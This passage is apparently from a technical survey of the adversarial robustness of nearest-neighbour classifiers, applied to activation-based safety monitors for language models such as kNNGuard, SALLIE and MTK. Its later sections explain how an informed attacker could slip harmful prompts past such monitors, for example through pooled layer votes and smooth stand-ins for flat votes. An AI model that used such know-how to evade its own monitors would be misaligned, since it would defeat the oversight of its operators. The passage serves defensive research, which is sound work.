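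The same study found some evidence that nearest-neighbour voting can be robust on simple data. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1, the one-neighbour classifier misclassified 27% of the digits, compared with 82% for a small neural network. The network did better on unaltered digits, with an error rate of 1.1% against 3.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder collection of clothing images, the two classifiers had similarly high error rates under attack, at 78% and 82%.

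### Why larger votes are harder to analyse

With more neighbours, the vote depends on which set of exemplars is nearest. Each set of *k* exemplars has its own region, which contains the points whose *k* nearest neighbours are that set. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) explain in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that a bank of *n* exemplars has up to *n* choose *k* such regions, each with up to *k*(*n* − *k*) flat boundaries. For a bank of 100 and *k* = 13, that is up to about 7 quadrillion regions with up to 1,131 boundaries each. In a balanced bank, half of the regions have a safe majority.

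Most of these regions would be empty in two dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions they generally aren't. For almost any arrangement of 100 points in 2,560-dimensional space, every set of 13 is the nearest set to some location. Some of those locations may be very far from any real activation, but an exact method has to show that before it can ignore them.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, call finding the exact shortest move that changes the vote intractable for k above 1. Their faster search finds short moves that change the vote, but it can't rule out shorter ones. *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) proposes a search that expands outwards from the given point through neighbouring regions. If such a search runs out of time, the distance it has fully covered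 is still a lower bound on the shortest move.

The lower bound of Wang, Liu and colleagues also extends to larger votes. Suppose all the exemplars lie on a line, with harmful ones at −1, 1 and 2 and safe ones at 4 and 6, and *x* starts at 0. With k = 1, *x* changes sides at 3, halfway between 2 and 4. With k = 3, two of the three nearest exemplars must be safe, so *x* has to be closer to 6 than to 1, and it changes sides at 3.5.

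The bound gives the same answer. The boundaries between the safe exemplar at 4 and the three harmful ones are at 3, 2.5 and 1.5, and those for the safe exemplar at 6 are at 4, 3.5 and 2.5. One harmful exemplar may remain among the three nearest, so we drop the largest number in each list and take the next largest, which gives 2.5 and 3.5. The attacker needs both safe exemplars among the three nearest, so the radius is at least 3.5. In general, with m = (k + 1)/2, the bound takes the m-th largest boundary distance for each safe exemplar and then the m-th smallest of the results.

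Wang, Liu and colleagues compared this bound with the shortest successful moves they could find, using images of the digits 0 and 8:

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the average radius | 2.268 | 2.230 | 2.201 | 2.193 | 2.183 |
| Average length of the shortest move found | 2.494 | 3.089 | 3.417 | 3.636 | 3.786 |

At k = 1 the two numbers differ by 10%, but at k = 9 the second is 73% larger. This could be because a larger vote makes the classifier much more robust, or because the search becomes worse at finding short moves.

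These methods also assume that every neighbour's vote counts equally. kNNGuard instead weights each vote by one divided by distance, so the score changes continuously within each region. A safe exemplar's weight grows without limit as *x* approaches it, so the radius for such a vote can't exceed the distance to the nearest safe exemplar, for any *k*. By contrast, an equal vote with *k* = 13 can still flag a point that lies exactly on a safe exemplar if most of the surrounding exemplars are harmful.

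### Fixed votes in growing banks

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied how the robustness radius changes as a bank grows. They assumed that the exemplars are drawn at random from a fixed population and that the attacker knows the whole bank.

A monitor that flags every prompt has an infinite radius everywhere, so a large radius alone doesn't make a monitor useful. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri therefore use astuteness, the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly and that have a radius of at least *r*. If a monitor judges 90 of 100 prompts correctly, but only 60 of those 90 have a radius of at least *r*, its accuracy is 90% and its astuteness at *r* is 60%.

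Their results depend on how certain the labels are. Let η(x) be the probability that a prompt whose activation is at *x* is harmful. The label is certain if η(x) is 0 or 1. The probability lies between 0 and 1 if people disagree about whether such prompts are harmful, or if the encoder places safe and harmful prompts at the same point.

Where the label is uncertain and *k* stays fixed, the robustness radius shrinks towards 0 as the bank grows. Suppose η is 0.9 everywhere around *x*, and *k* = 5. A given group of five neighbours has about a 0.9% chance of having a safe majority. But as the bank grows, more separate groups of five fit within any small distance of *x*. With 350 groups, there is a 95% chance that at least one has a safe majority, and the attacker can move *x* to the middle of that group. With *k* = 13, the chance that a given group has a safe majority falls to about 1 in 10,000,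 but a large enough bank will still contain such a group near *x*.

The proof uses the even rarer event that all *k* neighbours are safe, which is easier to handle and still certain to happen eventually. It requires η to vary continuously around *x* and the population to be spread out smoothly enough for the groups to exist. According to Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, the result also holds for data on a lower-dimensional surface, which may describe activations better.

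Measuring ordinary accuracy would not reveal this. As the bank grows, the accuracy of a one-neighbour classifier approaches 1 − 2R(1 − R), where *R* is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If η = 0.9 everywhere, R is 0.1 and the accuracy approaches 82%, so the monitor would look reasonably good in a static test even though the radius approaches 0 at every point.

A small *k* is enough where labels are certain. If all prompts within *r* of *x*, and slightly beyond, have the same label, then for any fixed *k* and a large enough bank, *x* must move at least *r* to change the vote. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reports a similar result for *k* = 1.

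Which case applies probably depends on the prompt. A blunt request for help with a crime may be surrounded only by harmful exemplars, while a question about medication doses could have both harmful and harmless neighbours. Ronchetti measured an AUROC of 0.81 for kNNGuard on short prompts, which suggests some overlap between the classes, although a small bank of exemplars can also cause errors when the classes don't overlap.

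### Letting the vote grow with the bank

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also proved that the nearest-neighbour vote becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is, if *k* grows at least as fast as √(dn log n). The Bayes optimal classifier is the best possible classifier, and it flags a prompt when η(x) is at least one half. Here *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the size of the bank.

The vote estimates the share of harmful prompts in a neighbourhood. For one neighbourhood chosen in advance, a few dozen exemplars might be enough. But an attacker who knows the bank can search for a neighbourhood where the estimate happens to be wrong, so the estimate has to be good in *every* neighbourhood at once. In *d* dimensions, spheres can pick out at most roughly n^(d+1) different subsets of *n* exemplars. The required *k* depends on the logarithm of this number, which gives the term *d*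 log *n*.

The guarantee covers *x* only if η stays clearly on one side of one half throughout the neighbourhoods of all points within *r* of *x*. The closer η is to one half, the larger *k* has to be. But *k* must also be a small share of the bank, so that the vote remains local. If the Bayes optimal classifier has a small robustness radius at *x*, a classifier that approximates it well will have one too.

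The theorem includes an unspecified constant. Setting it to 1, ignoring the margin and using natural logarithms gives a rough estimate of the scale. The two larger dimensions in the table are typical of activations in small language models.

| Exemplars (n) | Dimensions (d) | √(dn log n) | Share of the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,560 | 1,086 | 1,086% |
| 65,000 | 3,072 | about 47,000 | 72% |
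| 65,000 | 64 | about 6,800 | 10% |
| 65,000 | 20 | about 3,800 | 6% |
| 100 | 20 | 96 | 96% |

In the first row, the vote would need almost eleven times as many exemplars as the bank holds. The second row is possible but useless for a bank like SALLIE's, which is roughly this size and has about 20,000 malicious examples. At most 43% of the 47,000 nearest neighbours could be malicious, so a majority vote would never flag anything. To keep *k* at a tenth of the bank in 2,560 dimensions, an operator would need about 3.9 million exemplars. The monitors described earlier use between 3 and 40 neighbours.

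The theorem shows that a large *k* is sufficient for robustness, but Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left open whether it is necessary. A monitor that doesn't meet the condition has no guarantee from this theorem, but it isn't necessarily fragile. The true constant is also unknown, so the numbers in the table could be far too high or too low.

Later work suggests that the requirement may be much weaker, at least in one respect. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) compares the vote with a different ideal classifier, which agrees with the Bayes optimal one where data occur and elsewhere uses the label of the closest place where they do. For the vote to approach this ideal on every distribution, *k* must grow faster than log n, and that is also enough as long as *k* remains a shrinking share of the bank.

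The logarithm appears because the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with *k*, while the number of separate neighbourhoods grows roughly in proportion to the size of the bank. Log n is 4.6 for 100 exemplars and 11.1 for 65,000, which are similar to the values of *k* in use. But a growth rate doesn't determine how large *k* should be for a particular bank. This one also treats the number of dimensions as fixed, so any effect of high dimension is hidden in the constants.

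Activations may also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If all exemplars lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace, the relevant *d* is 20, because moving *x* at right angles to the subspace changes every squared distance by the same amount and can't change the ranking. The same may hold approximately for exemplars on a curved surface. For the large bank in the table, SALLIE's strongest compression, to 64 numbers, would reduce the required *k* from 47,000 to 6,800.

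For a bank of 100, a low intrinsic dimension helps much less. Even with d = 1, the formula gives 21, which is more than the 13 neighbours kNNGuard uses.

### Separating the labels

A builder can remove exemplars until the remaining safe and harmful ones are far apart, instead of increasing *k*. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri call a bank *r*-separated if every pair of exemplars with different labels is more than *r* apart.

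Suppose the bank is r-separated and a prompt lies at distance *t* from a harmful exemplar. Every safe exemplar is then more than r − t from the prompt. Moving the prompt by *s* leaves it at most t + s from the harmful exemplar and at least r − t − s from every safe one. With k = 1, the answer therefore can't change while *s* is below r/2 − t. If r = 2 and t = 0.3, the prompt must move at least 0.7 to change the answer.

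Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri state a guarantee of *r* − 2*t*, which appears to be twice the correct value. With a harmful exemplar at 0 and a safe one at 10, a prompt that starts at 0 changes sides at 5, not 10. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a gap of 2*r* to get a radius of *r*.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) proved in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* that when there is such a gap between the classes, nearest-neighbour voting approaches perfect astuteness as the bank grows. This holds even with *k* = 1, and for any *k* that shrinks towards zero as a share of the bank. Real data rarely have such a gap, so the builder has to create one.

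The pruning rule of Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri first takes a vote among many neighbours of each exemplar and counts the result as confident only if the majority is large enough. It always keeps an exemplar if its label matches this vote and all exemplars within *r* get the same confident result. From the rest, it keeps as many as it can without breaking the separation. Each new point then gets the label of its nearest remaining exemplar.

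They tested this rule on two-dimensional synthetic data, on estimating the age of abalone (a kind of shellfish) from seven measurements, and on images of the digits 1 and 7. Against attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, the rule beat the standard one-neighbour classifier on the synthetic and abalone data at every attack size. On the digits, it was slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. The attacks were simple and don't find the shortest possible move, so the results may overstate robustness.

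The rule also needs a lot of data. With the settings from these experiments, the vote on each exemplar in a bank of 100 would have to include 113 neighbours, which is more than the bank contains.

Yang and colleagues use a simpler method called adversarial pruning, which removes as few exemplars as possible so that all remaining exemplars with opposite labels are at least 2r apart. It links every safe and harmful exemplar that are less than 2r apart, then finds the smallest set whose removal breaks all the links. For example, if one harmful exemplar is too close to three safe ones, removing the harmful one means losing one exemplar instead of three. With two labels, standard algorithms solve this problem exactly and quickly.

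Adversarial pruning aims to approximate the classifier with the highest possible astuteness at *r*, rather than the Bayes optimal classifier, which can have very poor astuteness. For example, if the more likely label alternates in stripes narrower than *r*, every point is close to a boundary, so a classifier that always gives the same answer has higher astuteness. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved in 2020 that pruning followed by nearest-neighbour voting reaches the highest possible astuteness as the bank grows.

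Yang and colleagues tried the method on nine data sets with between 2 and 54 features, after compressing the images to 25 numbers. They measured distance as the largest change in any feature, on a scale from 0 to 1. For k = 1 they could calculate radii exactly, and the average radius increased on all nine data sets, by factors of 1.2 to 4.7. These are five of the results, at their main setting of r = 0.3:

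| Data | Exemplars before → after | Accuracy before → after | Average radius before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 483 → 473 | 95% → 95% | 0.137 → 0.193 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 → 11,128 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |
| Two types of clothing | 12,000 → 7,348 | 80% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
| Two interlocking half-moons | 2,000 → 1,144 | 92% → 84% | 0.058 → 0.161 |
| Diabetes | 568 → 379 | 69.5% → 66% | 0.035 → 0.164 |

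The averages include only test points that the classifier gets right, so they don't reflect lost accuracy. The radius increased most on the diabetes data, but the pruned classifier was only 66% accurate there. In another run, a three-neighbour classifier scored the same by giving every patient the same answer. On the cancer data, by contrast, the radius increased by 41% with no loss of accuracy.

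Requiring too large a gap between the classes can make the classifier useless. At r = 0.5, pruning left 6,000 of the 12,000 clothing images, which is the size of one class, and accuracy fell to 49.5%. If every safe exemplar is too close to every harmful one, the way to remove the fewest exemplars is to delete one of the two groups.

Across the nine data sets, pruning at r = 0.3 removed between 2% and 43% of the exemplars, and a bank of 50 safe and 50 harmful prompts has few to spare. Pruning also removes the exemplars nearest the boundary, which a builder may have added on purpose. For instance, the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in MTK's bank are likely to be among the closest to harmful exemplars.

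The remaining exemplars must also be close to the prompts the monitor will see, because the guarantee of *r*/2 − *t* disappears once *t* reaches *r*/2. Two exemplars of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so *t* must be below 1, which corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.5. If safe and harmful exemplars are at right angles, the cosine distance must be below 0.25. The average cosine distance of about 0.7 in Ronchetti's test is well outside both limits, although the nearest exemplar will be somewhat closer than the average of 13. Adding exemplars reduces *t*, but slowly when the data vary in many directions. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest exemplar takes about a million times as many exemplars.

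## What happened when deep nearest-neighbour defences for image classifiers were tested again?

The theory describes how far a point must move in activation space, but a real attacker can move it only by changing the input. Researchers have studied this most closely with image classifiers. From 2018 onwards, several groups built or attacked classifiers that take nearest-neighbour votes on a neural network's activations, much as today's monitors do. They worked with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them but a person still sees the original object.

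### Votes at every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) reasoned that if a network classifies an altered 6 as a 5, its first layers should still produce activations similar to those of other 6s, because the image still looks like a 6. At some later layer, the activations must start to resemble those of 5s. Checking every layer should therefore reveal the disagreement between layers.

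The defence stores the activations of all training images at every layer. For a new image, it finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer by cosine distance and counts each one's label as a vote. The network for handwritten digits has four layers, so each new image gets 300 votes, and the defence predicts the label with the most votes.

The method also computes a credibility score, which shows whether the winning label has as much support as ordinary images usually have. This score comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that compares a new case with held-out cases whose labels are known. Papernot and McDaniel held out 750 digits for this calibration set. For an image *x* and a candidate label *j*, they define

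α(x, j) = number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not *j*

p(x, j) = share of calibration images whose own α is at least α(x, j)

For a calibration image, α is the number of neighbours whose labels differ from the image's true label. The defence predicts the label with the largest *p*, and that value is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose the method finds five neighbours in each of three layers, and ten calibration images have α values of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 7. A new image has twelve neighbours labelled 6 and three labelled 5. For the label 6, α is 3, and two of the ten calibration images have a value of at least 3, so *p* is 0.2. For the label 5, α is 12 and *p* is 0. The method predicts a 6 with a credibility of 0.2. The credibility is low even though 80% of the neighbours agree, because the neighbours of most ordinary images agree more. If all 15 neighbours had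 been 6s, the credibility would have been 1.

This worked well on unusual inputs that nobody had designed to deceive the classifier. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own confidence averaged 33%. The votes in kNNGuard and SALLIE include no comparable check on whether a new prompt resembles anything in the bank.

They also ran a static test with three standard attacks on the plain network. The table gives the accuracy on altered digits.

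| Attack | Plain network | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| 100 small steps | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| Smallest change that fools the network | 0.7% | 94.4% |

The last attack stops as soon as the network gives a wrong answer, so most of the image's neighbours still have the right label. The 94.4% is therefore mainly a result of the attack stopping early. Papernot and McDaniel relied on credibility to catch the images that the vote misclassified, and found that these images usually had low credibility.

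### Why a vote gives an optimiser no slope

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the classifier's output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. A program calculates the gradient, changes all the pixels a little in the direction that helps the attacker, and repeats.

A plain vote has no useful gradient because it depends only on which exemplars are nearest. In the earlier example, the harmful exemplars are at −1, 1 and 2 on a line, the safe ones are at 4 and 6, and the prompt is at 0. With *k* = 3, the risk score is 1. It stays at 1 until the prompt reaches 1.5, where the safe exemplar at 4 replaces the harmful one at −1 and the score drops to 2/3. At 3.5 it drops again, to 1/3. Everywhere else the slope is zero. A program that tries a step of 0.01 in either direction from the starting point gets the same score, so it has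 no basis for choosing a direction.

But the robustness radius is still 3.5. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) makes the same point with a classifier that reports only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Hiding the percentages removes the slope, but the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats.

An attacker can get around the flat regions by following a smooth stand-in for the vote. On the line, this could be the distance to the safe exemplar at 6, which shrinks with every step to the right. The attacker could also train a second, smooth model to imitate the first and attack that one. If the attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the stand-in may have matched the real vote poorly.

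This problem was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and found that seven depended on missing or misleading gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

One of the seven was a detector that examines the distribution of an image's distances to its nearest neighbours at several layers. Its creators built it to study adversarial examples, but they also argued that it was hard to evade, because their own adaptive attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the stand-in used in that attack, which moved each image relative to its current neighbours, often the wrong direction for reaching a better set. They then ignored the detector and altered images until the network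 misclassified them with high confidence. The network's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the altered images as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

### The first adaptive test

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked their own method, and gave the attacker the whole training set. They used a single guide image as a stand-in for the nearest-neighbour vote. For each test image, the guide was the image from another class with the closest first-layer activation. They then altered the test image to make its first-layer activation match the guide's as closely as possible.

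Papernot and McDaniel let the attack change each pixel of a handwritten digit by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. It succeeded on 19.6% of the digits. On photographs of house numbers, with a limit of 0.1, it succeeded on 70%. They found the altered images somewhat reassuring because many looked ambiguous or had come to resemble the wrong digit. They argued that an attacker had to change an image's meaning to win the nearest-neighbour vote.

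This attack had a harder goal than necessary. The method pools votes from all layers, so an attacker can lose all 75 votes at the first layer and still win with 151 of the other 225. At any given layer, the image also only has to be closer to enough 5s than to 6s, rather than match one particular 5. The first layer processes the image least, so matching an activation there comes close to copying the guide image. This probably explains why so many of the altered digits looked wrong to a person.

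The 2018 results already gave some reason to doubt the test. The static attack with 100 small steps was not designed around the vote, yet it made the method misread 83% of digits at a limit of 0.25. The attack designed against the vote succeeded on only 20%, even at the looser limit of 0.3. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use an attack that doesn't account for it, so an attack designed against the defence is weak if it does much worse.

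### The 2019 re-evaluation

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked the same defence with a much closer approximation of its vote. In the real vote, a training image counts fully if it is among the 75 nearest and not at all otherwise. They replaced this jump with a smooth curve that falls steeply around the typical distance of the 75th neighbour. They then tried to gain votes from many images of a wrong digit at all four layers at once.

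They rebuilt the classifier with the original settings, including *k* = 75, and used 60,000 training images. It read 98.83% of unaltered digits correctly. They then ran both the old attack and the new one with a maximum pixel change of 0.2:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.83% |
| Match one guide image at the first layer | 88.91% |
| Follow a smooth version of the vote | 17.44% |

When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the limit Papernot and McDaniel had used, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. When Sitawarin and Wagner instead limited the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, accuracy at distances of about 3.4 was 50% under the old attack and 0.6% under the new one.

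In the example shown, most of the altured image's neighbours at the first layer still have the correct label, while almost all of those at the last layer have the wrong one. The layers disagree, as Papernot and McDaniel predicted, but the wrong label still wins when the votes are pooled across layers.

Credibility scores could in principle reveal this disagreement, and most of the altered images did score below 0.1, while about 55% of unaltered digits scored above 0.9. But rejecting every image below 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is poor for such an easy task. Even with this threshold, 28% of the altered images passed at a pixel limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. The equivalent for a safety monitor would be false alarms on nearly 8% of harmless prompts.

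Sitawarin and Wagner had spent little effort on tuning the attack. They still thought the approach promising and considered credibility a better warning sign than a network's own confidence. However, the remaining protection depended on the credibility score, which no attack, including this one, had yet tried to raise.

### Stronger attacks and partial repairs

In *AdvKNN*, published later in 2019, Li, Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to reproduce the share of nearest-neighbour votes for each digit, which gave attacks a gradient to follow. Using this network, an attack that takes many small steps reduced the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors on handwritten digits to about 6%, compared with 17% when the same attack targeted the plain network.

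The new attack also produced images with higher average credibility than the 2019 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner (0.46 against 0.10), while changing the images somewhat less. In one test, rejecting images with credibility below 0.5 removed 71% of the altered digits but also 48% of the unaltered ones. Li and colleagues did not propose a defence.

Other work had meanwhile changed which activations the vote used. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), also by Sitawarin and Wagner, uses those of a single late layer. A method by Dubey and colleagues combines activations from several layers and compresses them before the vote. Another defence from 2019 limits how much the network can magnify a small change in its input, which makes proofs of robustness possible.

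In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner compared several of these designs using an improved attack, which updates the list of neighbours as the image changes and starts from several places to make it less likely to get stuck. For each of 100 images of digits, they looked for the smallest change that fooled the classifier, then averaged the Euclidean lengths of these changes, rather than fixing a limit on the change and counting errors. They tested each design with an ordinary network and with one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on altered images with their correct labels.

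| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Vote at one late layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Vote on compressed activations (Dubey and colleagues) | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Adding the Deep k-Nearest Neighbors vote to an ordinary network increased the change needed to fool it by about 25%, from 1.40 to 1.75. Adversarial training alone roughly doubled the change needed, to 2.83. Adding a vote to the adversarially trained network lowered that figure to 2.46, although it raised accuracy on unaltered digits from 96.5% to 97.7%.

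The ranking also depended on the attack. The 2019 attack needed an average change of 2.01 to fool the method of Dubey and colleagues, which made the method look clearly more robust than the plain network. The new attack needed only 1.26, which made it look less robust than the plain network. All these figures are the lengths of changes that succeeded, so smaller successful changes may exist. Sitawarin and Wagner also caution that they tested this method only on handwritten digits, while its creators had designed it for a much larger and more varied collection of photographs.

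Fooling a vote on the raw pixels, with no network, took an average change of 2.19, more than fooling any of the votes that used an ordinary network. This suggests that much of the weakness comes from the encoder, which can turn a small change in the image into a large change in its activations. The raw-pixel vote was less accurate on unaltered digits, at 96.7%.

Credibility did better in this study than in the previous ones. When Sitawarin and Wagner required at least about 98% of the neighbours to have the wrong label, which gave a credibility of 0.275 or more, the average change rose from 1.75 to 3.39. When they required all the neighbours to have the wrong label, it was 4.03. Changes of this size were plainly visible and added features of the wrong digit to the image. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility might be a good filter for handwritten digits, but warned that a better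 attack could prove them wrong. The results of Li and colleagues support the warning, since their images reached an average credibility of 0.46 with an average change of about 3.0. However, the two groups trained their own networks and measured credibility differently.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, used harder images and proposed an attack and a defence. The attack changes the image to raise a smooth estimate of the chance that the vote is wrong, based on how similar the image is to its nearest neighbours in every class. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an adversarially trained network, *k* = 5 and a maximum pixel change of about 0.03. The attack left accuracy between 35% and 41%, depending on which layers voted, compared with between 51% and 61% for the two earlier attacks, by Li and colleagues and by Sitawarin and Wagner.

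The defence trains the network on photographs altered by the new attack, so that it learns to keep altered photographs close to others of their own class. This raised accuracy under the same attack by 5 to 8 percentage points, to between 43% and 46%. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the defence also helped against the two earlier attacks, but they did not design an attack specifically against the retrained network.

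They also tested an attacker who knew the network and the training data but not which layers the classifier used. When the classifier used one layer and the attack targeted another, accuracy rose to 49% or 55%. When the attack targeted both candidate layers, accuracy fell to 37–39%, close to the result with full knowledge. The attack also worked reasonably well when the attacker had to guess *k*.

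Some photographs were much harder to attack than others. Of the photographs that withstood the attack, 87% had 50 nearest neighbours that all belonged to the correct class, compared with 23% of those on which the attack succeeded. This fits the theory of the robustness radius, in which points surrounded by their own class must be moved further before they are misclassified.

### What carries over to language-model monitors

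Today's monitors also pool votes from several layers, so an attacker doesn't need to get safe neighbours at every layer. On Phi-3.5, SALLIE flags a text when it gets at least about 52 malicious votes out of 80. A prompt whose neighbours are all malicious at ten of the 16 layers and all safe at the other six gets only 50, so it passes. MTK is less vulnerable because it can flag a prompt for moving between the malicious and safe groups in an unusual way.

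A large bank of examples did not protect Deep k-Nearest Neighbors either. It had about 6,000 training images for each digit, compared with kNNGuard's 50 prompts for each label.

MTK's result against an informed attacker depended on a smooth approximation of the ranks. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was in a similar position after its first adaptive test. A better approximation then cut its accuracy at one limit on pixel changes from 89% to 17%, with no change to the defence. The attack success rates of 17% and 13% that Zhang and colleagues estimated are therefore best treated as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

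A failed attack on SALLIE or MTK could simply mean that the optimiser had no gradient to follow, because SALLIE counts plain votes and MTK uses ranks. This is less of a concern for kNNGuard, which weights votes by distance and so gives an attack more gradient information.

The repairs are harder to apply to language-model monitors. The largest gains for image classifiers came from retraining the network, but a nearest-neighbour monitor is attractive partly because it needs no training. If the monitor reads activations from the same model that answers users, retraining that model would also change its answers.

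The numbers for image classifiers don't apply to language-model monitors, because searching over prompts is harder than searching over images. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels by tiny amounts, and the gradient shows how to adjust each one. But a prompt is made of separate tokens, and replacing a single word can move the activation a long way in a direction that is hard to predict.

In another respect, the attacker of a language model has more freedom. In the image studies, an attack succeeds only if the change is small, because a large change could turn a picture of a 6 into a picture of a 5. A harmful prompt doesn't have to resemble an original, so the attacker can rewrite all of it, and a limit of 0.2 per pixel has no equivalent. But the rewritten prompt must still produce a useful answer, and the image studies have no similar requirement.

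The number of classes also affects how easily an attack succeeds. An attacker who wants a digit misclassified can choose whichever of the nine wrong labels is easiest to reach, and with ten labels, a wrong one may win with far less than half of the votes. Against a safety monitor, the only wrong answer that helps the attacker is "safe", and the operator can set the threshold so that a prompt needs a large majority of safe votes to pass. But the safe class covers every harmless subject that people ask about, so its exemplars may be spread much more widely in activation space than the images of any one digit, which would give an attacker more places to aim for.

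## Can a guarantee about activations be turned into a guarantee about prompts?

The robustness radius is a distance between activations, but an attacker can only change the input. If a tiny change to the input can move the activation a long way, even a large radius gives little protection.

### From activations back to inputs

The Lipschitz constant *L* of an encoder is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If f(x) is the activation for input *x*, then for every pair of inputs

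|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′|

Suppose the activation of *x* has a robustness radius of *r*. A change of size *s* to the input moves the activation by at most *Ls*, and the vote can't change until the activation has moved by at least *r*. The attacker therefore needs

s ≥ r / L

With r = 1 and L = 10, the input must change by at least 0.1. With L = 1,000, the guarantee shrinks to 0.001. On an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 could mean altering one pixel by a tenth of its range. Most image files store 256 levels per pixel, in steps of about 0.004, so a guarantee of 0.001 is smaller than any change such a file can store.

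A large *L* doesn't show that an attack exists, because the encoder may stretch only a few unusual inputs that much. Only the ratio *r*/*L* matters, since dividing every activation by 100 would lower both *L* and *r* a hundredfold.

The usual way to bound *L* is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. This method takes little computation but usually gives a bound that is much too high. If each of 32 layers can at most double a distance, the bound is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A real change would grow that much only if, at every layer, it pointed in the direction that the layer stretches most.

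### Nearest neighbours on a less sensitive encoder

*L* can also be kept small by design. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) explores this for images. Its basic method takes a vote among the 75 nearest training images, compared at one late layer. Sitawarin and Wagner tested it on handwritten digits with several encoders and measured how much each encoder can amplify small changes to real test images, which is a local version of *L*.

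| Encoder | Local stretch | Accuracy | Average change needed to fool the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (vote on raw pixels) | 1 | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| Ordinary network | 26.2 | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| Autoencoder | 1.5 | 95.1% | 3.07 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.1 | 96.8% | 2.09 |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.8 | 97.3% | 3.04 |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an image and then reproduce it, and a variational autoencoder adds randomness to the compressed version. The less sensitive encoders were mostly harder to fool. The variational autoencoder was an exception, probably because *r* matters as well as *L*. The plain autoencoder reached 3.07 without adversarial training, but a vote on raw pixels was almost as accurate and slightly harder to fool.

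On the CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training made a much larger difference. Fooling an adversarially trained network took an average change of 1.24, and adding the vote raised this to 2.30. With an ordinary network, the vote lowered the average from 0.21 to 0.14. The adversarially trained version classified 79% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 93% for the ordinary one.

These averages describe successful attacks, so they aren't guarantees. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner published an improved attack that cut the average from 2.93 to 2.30 for a similar design on digits, also with an adversarially trained network. The CIFAR-10 result comes from the older kind of attack, so it may also be too high.

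The 2019 paper also contains a version with a guarantee. It uses a single nearest neighbour and an encoder built so that *L* = 1. Let *m* be the distance from the new activation to the nearest exemplar of a wrong class, minus the distance to the nearest exemplar of the right class. Changing the input by *s* moves the activation by at most *s*, so each distance changes by at most *s*. The gap *m* therefore shrinks by at most 2*s*, and the answer can't change while *s* is below *m*/2. For other values of *L*, the limit is *m*/(2*L*).

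This is simpler than the exact formula for the radius, but it can be much too low. In the earlier example, with exemplars at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a new point at (1, 3), the distances are 3.16 and 4.24, so the guarantee is 0.54. The true radius is 1.

When Sitawarin and Wagner used first-layer activations on handwritten digits, the guaranteed radius averaged 0.86. It was at least 0.5 for 80% of test images and at least 1 for 36%. Their attack on this version needed an average change of 1.82, so the true average radius should lie between 0.86 and 1.82.

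Deeper layers gave weaker guarantees. The average guarantee was 0.39 at the most compressed layer, compared with 0.96 for a vote on raw pixels. An encoder with L = 1 can't stretch distances but can shrink them, and each layer brought different digits closer together, which reduced *m*. The deeper layers were only slightly more accurate on this easy task, at 97.5% compared with 96.8% for raw pixels.

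### What survives for transformers

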